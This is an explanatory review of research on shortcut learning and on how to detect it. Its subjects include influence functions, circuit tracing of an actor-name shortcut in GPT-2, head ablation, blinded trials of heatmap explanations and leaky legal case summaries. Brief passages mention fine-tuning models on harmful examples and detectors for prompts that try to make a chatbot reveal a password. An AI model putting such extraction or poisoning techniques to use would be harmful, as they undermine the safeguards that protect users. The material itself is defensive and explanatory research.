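Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs and applied the method to HANS pairs that the model wrongly labeled "entailment". They counted a result as a success if the top word in the retrieved training pair occurred in both the premise and the hypothesis. They also tested film reviews that contain a rating such as "6/10", where success meant that a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five words. They retrieved examples either with RIF, a variant of influence functions, or by the similarity of BERT's internal representations.

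| Retrieval | Highlighting | HANS | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | | 16.7% | 1.7% |
| None (words of the test input only) | Integrated gradients | | 78% |
| RIF | None (all words count equally) | 32.0% | 0% |
| RIF | Gradient | 37.9% | 98% |
| RIF | Integrated gradients | 39.5% | 78% |
| Similarity | Gradient | 71.6% | 84% |
| Similarity | Integrated gradients | 80.9% | 53% |
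| Similarity | Classifier trained to separate top- and bottom-ranked examples | | 99% |

With RIF, highlighting improved the HANS result by only 6 to 8 points. Similarity did much better, but the table omits its success rate without highlighting, which would explain why. Training pairs that resemble a HANS pair probably share most of their words, so even a randomly chosen word would often count as a success.

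The combined methods had a clearer advantage on film reviews, though integrated gradients on the review itself found the rating in 78% of cases. The best combination for ratings was not the best for word overlap, and no version did well on both without using similarity.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used the methods to find cues that nobody had reported in these datasets, and confirmed them with behavioral tests. In a hate-speech classifier, masking "white" changed 33% of the predictions for tweets containing it, and masking "!" changed 8%, compared with 2% for a random word. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the most influential training examples for a question like "Is X the same as Y?" often had the same form. Changing the question to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but the model reversed only 23% of them.

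### Nine students look for planted cues

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a user study with nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning. The researchers planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews as cues to the label. The students saw ten misclassified reviews for each task and could try their own inputs on the model.

| Shown to students | Cues identified correctly | Inputs tried | Minutes |
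|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Word scores for the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with highlighted words | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

The result for plain training examples is striking, even with so few students. Most who received them gave up early, perhaps because it is hard to find one suspicious adjective in ten film reviews. The gap between the other two methods is less certain, because students with highlighted training reviews also ran more behavioral tests, which may account for some of their success. All the planted cues were words, so the study doesn't show whether training examples help people notice a relation such as overlap.

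Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that Han and colleagues already knew which cue they were looking for. The method Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose doesn't need a named cue, but it needs test examples on which the shortcut causes errors, and they call this requirement its biggest caveat. For word overlap, those examples came from HANS.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence estimates with the results of retraining, using networks small enough for the Hessian to be computed exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, but 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the Hessian was exact, errors in estimating it can't explain these drops.

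*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) attributes most of the mismatch to the fact that influence functions and retraining measure different things. Retraining starts from scratch and may end in a different solution. An influence function estimates how the trained model would change if it adjusted to the removal of one example while staying close to its current state and keeping its other predictions much the same. Bae and colleagues found that the estimates match the effect of this adjustment well. For finding the source of a shortcut, this effect may even be more useful than that of retraining, since the auditor wants to understand an existing model.

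Retraining is also a noisy standard, because the same data can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should instead predict how the whole range of possible models shifts when the training data changes. They prove that influence functions approximate this shift under certain assumptions, which don't require the loss to have a single lowest point. The 100 copies of BERT differed so much on HANS that retraining once without a given example would reveal almost nothing about that example's effect.

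Many examples can teach the same shortcut, so removing any one of the MultiNLI pairs that fit the overlap rule would probably make no difference. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how a small language model learns grammar, warns that influence scores may miss this redundancy.

### Influence functions in larger language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) scaled influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Later tests of how well influence functions work have given conflicting results.

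Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models of about 7 billion parameters on 20 harmful examples mixed with some 230 harmless ones. The harmful examples were responsible for the models' harmful answers, because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone had almost no effect. Three influence methods ranked a harmful example first in at most 21% of cases, while comparing the model's internal representations of the examples did so in at least 96%. As with HANS, similarity outperformed influence when the training examples counted as correct were of the same kind as the test input.

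Much of the error comes from the approximations. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 400 copies of GPT-2 on different subsets of the data and measured how well each method predicted the results. Two methods based on influence functions, EK-FAC and TrackStar, had rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.18. MAGIC, which traces the effect of each example through every step of training, reached 0.98. But researchers can use MAGIC only if they run the training themselves, so it can't explain how a finished model from another company learned a shortcut in pre-training.

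In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influential examples contain the feature that the model learned from them, which is the closest recent equivalent to the HANS question. They used GPT-2-type models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the text and another on the same text with the pattern filtered out. They then studied only test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed text was very likely responsible for the difference.

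With the best influence method, the share of the ten most influential sentences that contained the pattern was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". Many of the other sentences were related, such as one about a boy who hurt "his knee". A simple keyword search scored 100% on reflexives but did worse than the best influence method on two of the other three patterns.

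Sindlinger and colleagues calculated these figures by subtracting each training sentence's influence on an incorrect version, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the correct one. For reflexives, the correct sentence alone wasn't enough to retrieve the right examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the similar problem that influence on a single test input favors training examples with similar wording. It replaces the test input's loss with a direction inside the model that represents a concept, such as "evil". In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, retraining without the examples this method ranked highest substantially improved the models' behavior.

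A contrast could also improve the HANS experiment. For the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer", a researcher could compute each training pair's influence on the answer to "The lawyer visited the doctor", then subtract its influence on the answer to "The attorney called on the physician". The two hypotheses mean nearly the same thing, but only the first reuses the premise's words. If the training pairs with the largest differences still had unusually high word overlap, similarity in topic or meaning would be a much less likely explanation for their influence.

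## Actor names in film reviews: a shortcut located inside GPT-2

Influence functions and word scores can both identify a cue, but neither shows how a model uses the cue to choose a label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced that process inside GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, after training it to classify film reviews.

The ActorCorr dataset consists of IMDB reviews with a planted shortcut. A program replaces the name of an actor mentioned in a review with Morgan Freeman's if the review is positive and Adam Sandler's if it is negative. Unlike made-up tokens such as "zeroa", these names fit naturally into a review, and the model has already learned them in pre-training.

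### Reliance on the names

To measure reliance, Eshuijs and colleagues compared accuracy on reviews without a planted name and on reviews with the misleading one, such as a negative review that mentions Freeman. Accuracy fell from 84.09% to 54.30% for reviews of one sentiment and from 69.91% to 33.43% for the other. They call the average drop the Anti-Correlated Accuracy Change (ACAC):

$$\mathrm{ACAC} = \frac{(84.09 - 54.30) + (69.91 - 33.43)}{2} \approx 33 \text{ points}$$

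Behavioral testing showed that the misleading name more than halved the model's accuracy in the second group, leaving it well below the 50% expected from guessing.

A later experiment makes it unlikely that accuracy dropped simply because any substituted name confuses the model. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used the same two actors with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. Its accuracy was 76% on the original reviews and 57% with the misleading name, but 87% with the matching one, an increase that general confusion would not have caused. Some of the effect could still come from what the model learned about the actors in pre-training. Giving Sandler the positive reviews and Freeman the negative ones would test this.

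Eshuijs and colleagues also varied how often the names appear in the training data (frequency) and how reliably they match the label (purity). The model's reliance on the names varied with both. By default, the names appeared in only about 0.3% of reviews (72 of 24,862), though one passage in the paper gives the figure as 0.03%.

Frequency alone doesn't determine how strong a shortcut becomes. Grunenwald and colleagues put names in 5% of the training reviews, far more than the GPT-2 default, yet measured an ACAC of only 18.6 points. It was 16.0 at 10% and 29.1 at 25%. They froze DistilBERT and trained only a final layer, which limited the model's ability to learn the shortcut. The names also didn't match the sentiment in some training reviews, which made the shortcut less useful.

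Reliance also differed widely between the GPT-2 models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, much as the 100 copies of BERT differed on HANS.

### Attention heads, logit difference and path patching

GPT-2 represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. It makes its prediction from the last token's vector, so the name "Freeman" in the first sentence of a review can affect the prediction only if some component of the model moves information about it to that vector.

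*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how an attention head reads information from the vectors of some tokens and writes it into the vector of another. The head gives each token it reads a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each head adds its output to the receiving vector, so researchers can examine each head's contribution separately. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

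Researchers use the logit difference to see which label a contribution favors. A logit is the raw score a model gives an answer before converting its scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". A difference of 0 means the model gives both labels the same probability, while a difference of 2 means it gives "positive" a probability of about 88% relative to "negative". Because head outputs add up, researchers can also estimate how much each head directly raises or lowers the difference.

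A head's direct push doesn't show where its information came from. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to trace this. Applied to an actor's name, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a review that mentions Freeman and save its internal activations.
2. Run it on the same review with a different name and save those too.
3. Run the first review again, but replace the output of one head with its output from the second run. Make the replacement only along a chosen path, for example from that head directly to the final prediction, and hold the other heads outside the path at their original values.
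4. Measure the change in the logit difference.

Suppose the difference is +3 with Freeman and −1 with Sandler, so changing the name has an effect of 4. If patching one path lowers the difference from +3 to +1, that path accounts for half of the effect. Researchers can then look for the earlier parts of the model that supply the head with its information.

Geiger and colleagues used a simpler version of this method. They swapped vectors and let each change affect everything after it, instead of testing one route at a time.

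### From a name to a label

The route that Eshuijs and colleagues found has two main stages. An early layer adds information to the vector of the actor's name. A few heads in late layers, which the researchers call "Label Heads", then read that vector and push the prediction toward the label associated with the actor.

Patching this whole circuit restored 57% of the name's effect in one comparison and 69% in another. The circuit is therefore a major route from the name to the label. Claiming that a known internal process carries a model's dependence on a cue requires this kind of evidence, which neither HANS nor influence functions could provide for word overlap.

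The remaining 43% and 31% must depend on something outside the patched circuit. The name may also act through weaker heads or through the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Some of the effect may arise only when several parts change together, in which case their separate contributions would not add up to 100%. Explaining 57% of the effect is useful, but disabling the circuit may not remove the shortcut.

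Showing that a head matters is also different from showing what it does. Philip Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B, where a set of heads was important for adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's output within the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But output from another prompt with the same operation raised it by 1.34, so the head did not carry a specific instruction to add.

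A similar control for the Label Heads would be to move their output from a review that mentions Freeman into one that mentions neither actor, then repeat this with their output from a review that mentions an unrelated actor. If only the output from the Freeman review pushed the prediction toward "positive", the case that these heads carry a label would be stronger.

### Tracing a head's output back to tokens

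Eshuijs and colleagues used their finding to develop a new feature attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). HTA traces the intermediate decisions of individual attention heads back to the input tokens, whereas other methods start from the model's final output.

This is possible because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it reads. For a set of heads $H$, the contribution of token $j$ to the logit difference at the last position, $N$, is

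$$\mathrm{score}(j) = \sum_{h \in H} A^h_{N,j}\; \left(W_O^h W_V^h x_j^h\right) \cdot \left(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

$A^h_{N,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives token $j$, and $x_j^h$ is the token's vector when it enters the head's layer. The matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ convert what the head reads into what it writes. The vectors $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the directions that raise the scores for the two labels. (The formula leaves out the rescaling that GPT-2 applies to its vectors.)

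For example, suppose a head gives "Freeman" a weight of 0.6, and its output for that token, before weighting, adds 5 toward "positive". The score is 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the head gives "the" a weight of 0.4 but its output for that token adds only 0.1, the score is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. To score high, a token therefore needs both a high weight and an output that favors one label.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients. LIME and integrated gradients can give a name a low score if the rest of the review determines the answer. HTA can still give the name a high score because it measures what the heads extracted from it, whether or not other evidence outweighed it. HTA is therefore more sensitive to a shortcut that rarely decides the outcome, but less suitable for explaining why a particular review got its label. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME may need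 thousands.

The choice of heads can bias such a comparison. If an auditor uses heads that path patching has already linked to actor names, HTA has information that the other two methods lack. HTA would also miss any cue that affects the prediction without passing through the chosen heads.

Another problem is that by a late layer, the vector for "Freeman" may contain information from earlier words in the review. If the text says "the brilliant Morgan Freeman", part of the score for "Freeman" may come from "brilliant". Replacing the name and keeping the adjective would separate their effects.

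### Switching off the heads

Knowing which heads handled the shortcut let Eshuijs and colleagues repair the model without retraining it. When they switched those heads off, the ACAC fell from 30 points to 6, so the heads have a large effect on the model's answers.

After the repair, the "good" actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. If the average drop is 6 points, the "bad" actor's name must have lowered accuracy on positive reviews by only about 1 point. The repair therefore nearly eliminated the shortcut for the "bad" actor's name but left a substantial part of it for the "good" actor's.

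Averaging can hide more if the two effects have opposite signs. Grunenwald and colleagues reduced DistilBERT's ACAC from 18.6 to 4.9 points with a training method that penalizes cues whose reliability differs between two sets of training reviews. But the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.8 points in negative reviews, while it raised accuracy by 5.1 points in positive reviews. The average size of the effect, ignoring its direction, was about 10 points, twice the ACAC. The method also lowered accuracy on the original reviews from 76% to 72%.

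A much simpler repair for ActorCorr would be to replace every actor's name with a placeholder before the model reads the review. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the auditor has to know that names are the problem. Eshuijs and colleagues knew because they had planted the names. Internal access let them locate the shortcut and disable it there, but they didn't need it to discover the cue.

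### When other heads take over

Switching off an attention head can change what the rest of the model does. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that copy a person's name into the answer, and "backup" heads that do this only when the first group is disabled. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation when whole attention layers are removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models of several families and sizes compensate when a single head is disabled. The compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between texts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Part of it came from the automatic rescaling of the model's vectors rather than from other heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose the main ones in the intact model,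 so disabling the main heads reveals this opposition rather than causing it.

Compensation doesn't undermine the 6-point result, because the ACAC measures the model's final answers after any compensation. But it does make the search for responsible heads less reliable. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small ranked low when the researchers disabled one head at a time, and high once they had disabled the primary heads. The ranking's score for identifying the backups rose from 0.60 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Repeating the search on the repaired ActorCorr model might therefore reveal heads responsible for the remaining 11-point drop.

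### Other models and cues

ActorCorr tests only one kind of cue, a person's name, in a small, old model. The most important heads differed even among the GPT-2 models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained, so an auditor can't rely on a list of heads from one model to decide which to disable in another.

Some newer models also have shortcuts that depend on very few heads. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, added irrelevant details to physics problems, such as the torque of a separate machine, and measured how much Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the right answer fell. Disabling four heads in one layer removed the drop on 20 problems, and one head accounted for almost all of the effect. But the intervention overcorrected, making the model more confident with a distracting number than with the original one. The same procedure had no reliable effect in a Llama or DeepSeek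 model.

The success of repairs based on a model's internals can also depend on the cue. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) trained two models of about a billion parameters on data with different shortcuts. Its repair discouraged the models from representing the cue and the label in similar directions. This helped with capitalization and word overlap, but did little for a speaker's name at the start of the text, because the directions for that cue and the label were already almost unrelated.

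In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), Khan, P and Shaik studied a name shortcut that nobody had planted. Their model, Laya, chooses among answers that each have a short name and a description. When they attached the names to the wrong descriptions, a fine-tuned version chose the option with the correct answer's name, rather than the one with its description, on 67% of 320 sampled questions. Blocking the model from reading the names in four middle layers reduced this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. No single head accounted for more than 9 points, so a search for a few decisive heads, like those in GPT-2, would have missed most of the mechanism.

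Khan and colleagues also trained a version on examples with shuffled names, and it followed the misplaced name in only 11% of all 951 questions. When they blocked this version from reading the descriptions, it again followed the name in more than half of the sample. The model still read the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them, so a behavioral test would suggest that training had largely removed the shortcut when it had not.

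## Shortcuts nobody has named in advance: blinded trials and search methods

Unlike Eshuijs and colleagues, an auditor who receives a finished model rarely knows which cue to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attribution still helps then. The experiments used images, so their figures don't carry over to language models, but researchers also use several of the compared methods on text.

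### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. They planted a cue in the training images of a single class. The cue was a small text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as a shortcut model if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class. A clean model reassigned fewer than 10%, whichever cue they added. This behavioral test provides the known answer, as it did for planted words in text.

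They then compared heatmaps, which are pictures of the attribution score of each pixel:

| Measure | What it compares | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The shortcut model's heatmap for an image with the cue, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | The two models' heatmaps for an image without the cue | Low similarity |
| False alarm | The two models' heatmaps for an image with the cue | Low similarity |

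The cause-for-concern measure simulates an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the clean model's heatmap with the ideal one. Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the tag. "Three methods" refers to the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network.

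| Measure | Hands, three methods | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, three methods | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag whether the model relied on it or ignored it. On dog photos, the clean model's heatmaps resembled the ideal picture of the tag about as closely as the shortcut model's did, and more closely with the plain gradient (0.76 versus 0.71). An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it.

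Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag, but their cause-for-concern scores support this only for guided backpropagation. For the other methods, heatmaps from the clean model and the one trained with the tag were only weakly similar, which is a good result by the paper's own definition. This difference may not help much in practice, because an auditor has no clean model for comparison, and two clean models might differ just as much. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the cue was known.

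The study covered two other kinds of attribution. One of them, TCAV, tests a concept that the auditor supplies as a set of example images. It finds the direction in the network's internal representations that separates those images from others, then measures how a class score changes along that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it missed the blur. It raised no false alarms. When the researchers supplied only medical concepts such as the wrist, the results for shortcut and clean models were statistically indistinguishable.

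Influence functions responded to all three cues. For a tagged test image, for instance, more of the top-ranked training images had the tag if the model relied on it. But the auditor first has to choose a tagged image and then notice what the top-ranked images share.

### Two hundred participants

Adebayo and colleagues also showed explanations of dog-breed models to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant cue and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

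| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No method led uninformed participants to reject the shortcut model, and only TCAV led participants who knew of the risk to reject it. The explanations may still have had some effect, since uninformed participants gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 with any of them and 4 with none. The paper marks these results as statistically significant. But a lower rating doesn't show that anyone noticed the cue. Training images lowered the clean model's rating too, and informed participants with no explanation rated the shortcut model a point higher than the clean one.

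The nine students in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' study did better at finding planted words, but they saw only misclassified reviews and could test their own inputs on the model.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault. For a task with a planted stripe, they made one set of ideal artificial heatmaps and another of pure noise. Both sets scored about 0.99 for cause for concern and for false alarms. A measure that can't distinguish a perfect method from a useless one can't be used to judge real methods. The objection may not fully apply to the original results, because Adebayo and colleagues report that two random images scored close to 0 in their tests. The two teams may have prepared their images differently.

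Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different test, in which a classifier takes the auditor's place:

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted cue and 100 on clean images.
2. Collect explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the other 60 networks. An accuracy of 50% means that it found nothing useful in them.

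They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the cue. The ranges below cover the three cues.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of images that lacked the cue and came from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues see no obvious sign in those heatmaps that a person could use.

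The reply shows that explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut that people miss, but not that an auditor could find an unknown cue. The classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, and half of them relied on the same cue as the shortcut models in the test. Anyone who can train those networks already knows the cue and could add it to some images and watch the output. A fairer test would train the classifier on networks that rely on the square or the stripe, then check whether it recognizes networks that rely on noise. Even then, a correct verdict wouldn't identify the cue. The study also involved no human participants, so it doesn't refute the results of the blinded trial.

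*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to deal with cues that are hard to see. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chest X-ray classifier uses signs of the patient's sex, which people can't easily see in the image. The method ranks image regions by their attribution scores across a whole test set, for three models: the classifier, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict sex. If the classifier's ranking is more similar to the sex model's ranking than the balanced model's ranking is, this is evidence of a shortcut. The auditor doesn't have to see the cue, but does have to name sex as the suspected attribute and know the sex recorded for each patient.

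### Clustering heatmaps

Search methods try to reduce thousands of explanations to a few patterns that a person can examine. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this by grouping heatmaps produced by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

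The search, called spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy, has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse photos.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, which works from the similarities between pairs.
4. Use the mathematical output of the clustering to judge which groups are clearly separate, and show those to a person.

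For one classifier of horse photos, the search produced four groups of heatmaps. One group centered on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two centered on a source tag in the corner, one in portrait photos and the other in landscape photos. About a fifth of the horse photos in the dataset have this tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

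Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that it can discover an unknown one. A second classifier, a neural network, needed square images, so the software padded the borders of each photo. Around aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. SpRAy grouped the affected photos separately, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

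Both cues stay near the edge of the picture, so the shrunken heatmaps look alike. A word like "not" can appear anywhere in a sentence, so a version for text has to compare which words score high instead of where they are. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* did this successfully with a planted word.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger collections by plotting each heatmap as a point on a two-dimensional map, which a person then inspects. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images break the usual link between cue and label. The second limitation is serious because a model is especially likely to learn a cue that has few exceptions.

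### Searching text with a grammar

In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) search the data instead of the model. Their program first learns a grammar from unlabeled text. The grammar is a set of rules for building sentences out of smaller parts, and each rule has a probability. For natural language inference (NLI), one tree generates both sentences. Its leaves are pairs, such as "man/woman" for a replaced word, or an empty symbol and "tall" for an added one.

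The program then finds the most probable tree for each training example and treats every complete branch as a possible cue. It ranks the branches by their mutual information with the label:

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{y} p(y,z) \log \frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}$$

$Z$ is 1 if the example contains the branch and 0 if it doesn't, and $Y$ is the label. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan and colleagues used for single words. Here it is averaged over all combinations of $z$ and $y$, so a branch must be fairly common as well as predictive to rank high. These are some of the top patterns in 65,000 SNLI pairs:

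| Change from premise to hypothesis | Example | Usual label | Pairs | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite subject | man → woman | Contradiction | 1,235 | 91% |
| Opposite verb | standing → sitting | Contradiction | 695 | 93% |
| Added adjective | (none) → tall | Neutral | 1,945 | 72% |
| Same verb | walking → walking | Entailment | 1,326 | 68% |
| More general subject | a man → a person | Entailment | 9,009 | 46% |

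Most of these patterns involve both sentences, so neither a hypothesis-only baseline nor a list of word scores would reveal them. In film reviews, the same method grouped ratings written in different forms, including "3 out of 10" and "my grade: d". It also found a natural version of the cue in ActorCorr. Reviews mentioning names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll were negative 95.5% of the time, while those mentioning names such as Walter Matthau and James Stewart were positive 88.6% of the time.

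A pattern on the list isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who is standing usually isn't sitting, so seeing both words is often a valid reason to answer "contradiction". The inference fails when the two words describe different people or things.

To see whether BERT used the patterns, Friedman and colleagues first compared its accuracy on pairs with the pattern's usual label and pairs with a different label. For opposite verbs, accuracy was 99.4% on pairs with the usual label and 55.6% on the others. As with the Hard examples in SNLI, this gap could have other causes, so they also edited pairs.

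In one example, the premise is "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and the hypothesis says that the dogs are playing with a ball. Changing "a ball" to "a white ball" introduces an opposite color without creating a contradiction. In 71% of such cases, BERT answered "contradiction" to at least one edited version, although it had labeled the original correctly. The error rate was 46% for added adjectives and 22% for more general subjects. Counting a failure on any one of several edits inflates these rates. A control such as "a wooden ball" would have shown how much of the 71% was due to the opposite color rather than the extra adjective.

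The computation needed to parse a pair of sentences grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies it by 64, and the search program had to skip about a fifth of SNLI. The program also converts all text to lower case, so it could not find a shortcut based on capitalization, one of the cues that Singh planted.

### Verdicts that leak into case summaries

Two text studies from 2026 combine a search for suspicious features with tests that remove them. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict whether a claim in a UK employment tribunal succeeds. The models read a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. Language models extracted both from the tribunal's written judgment, whose writers already knew the outcome, so a phrase such as "claimant failed to" can give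 the result away.

Legal experts marked 289 of the 1,128 test claims as leaky, meaning the text hinted at the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers scored higher on leaky claims than on clean ones. The exception used only single words, which rarely reveal an outcome by themselves. The gap alone doesn't prove the models used the hints, since leaky claims may also be more clear-cut.

The researchers then examined the best model, a linear one that scores a text by adding up a weight for each three-word phrase in it. The weights are therefore a completely faithful account of how the model reaches its score. DeepSeek, a large language model, reviewed all 5,000 phrases without seeing their weights and flagged 200 as leaky. The flagged phrases were more likely than others to have very large weights.

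Finally, Watson and colleagues removed the flagged phrases. They measured performance with macro-F1, which weights the three possible outcomes (win, loss and other) equally.

| Condition | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested with all phrases | 62.27 |
| Trained with all phrases, tested without the flagged ones | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested without the flagged phrases | 61.62 |
| Trained on the flagged phrases only | 56.07 |
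| Legal experts given the same input | About 51 |

The flagged phrases are enough for a fairly good score, but the full model loses only 1.4 points without them. Watson and colleagues say the model relies heavily on such phrases, but that is hard to reconcile with such a small loss. A model can also assign large weights to phrases that rarely occur.

They interpret the recovery to 61.62 as a sign that the model can extract genuine legal information. But the model might equally have found other leaks, because the rest of the text still comes from finished judgments. Documents written before the decision would be a better test. Watson and colleagues cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance dropped with such documents, though they note that these may also omit relevant facts.

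The list of flagged phrases is doubtful. A law professor and a doctoral candidate who checked 30 phrases agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, little better than chance. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common type of claim about unpaid wages, which a claimant would know before any hearing. Removing 200 equally common unflagged phrases would show whether the flagged ones are special.

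### Features that depend on one dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts in total. Most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can often label a prompt correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. A separate classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

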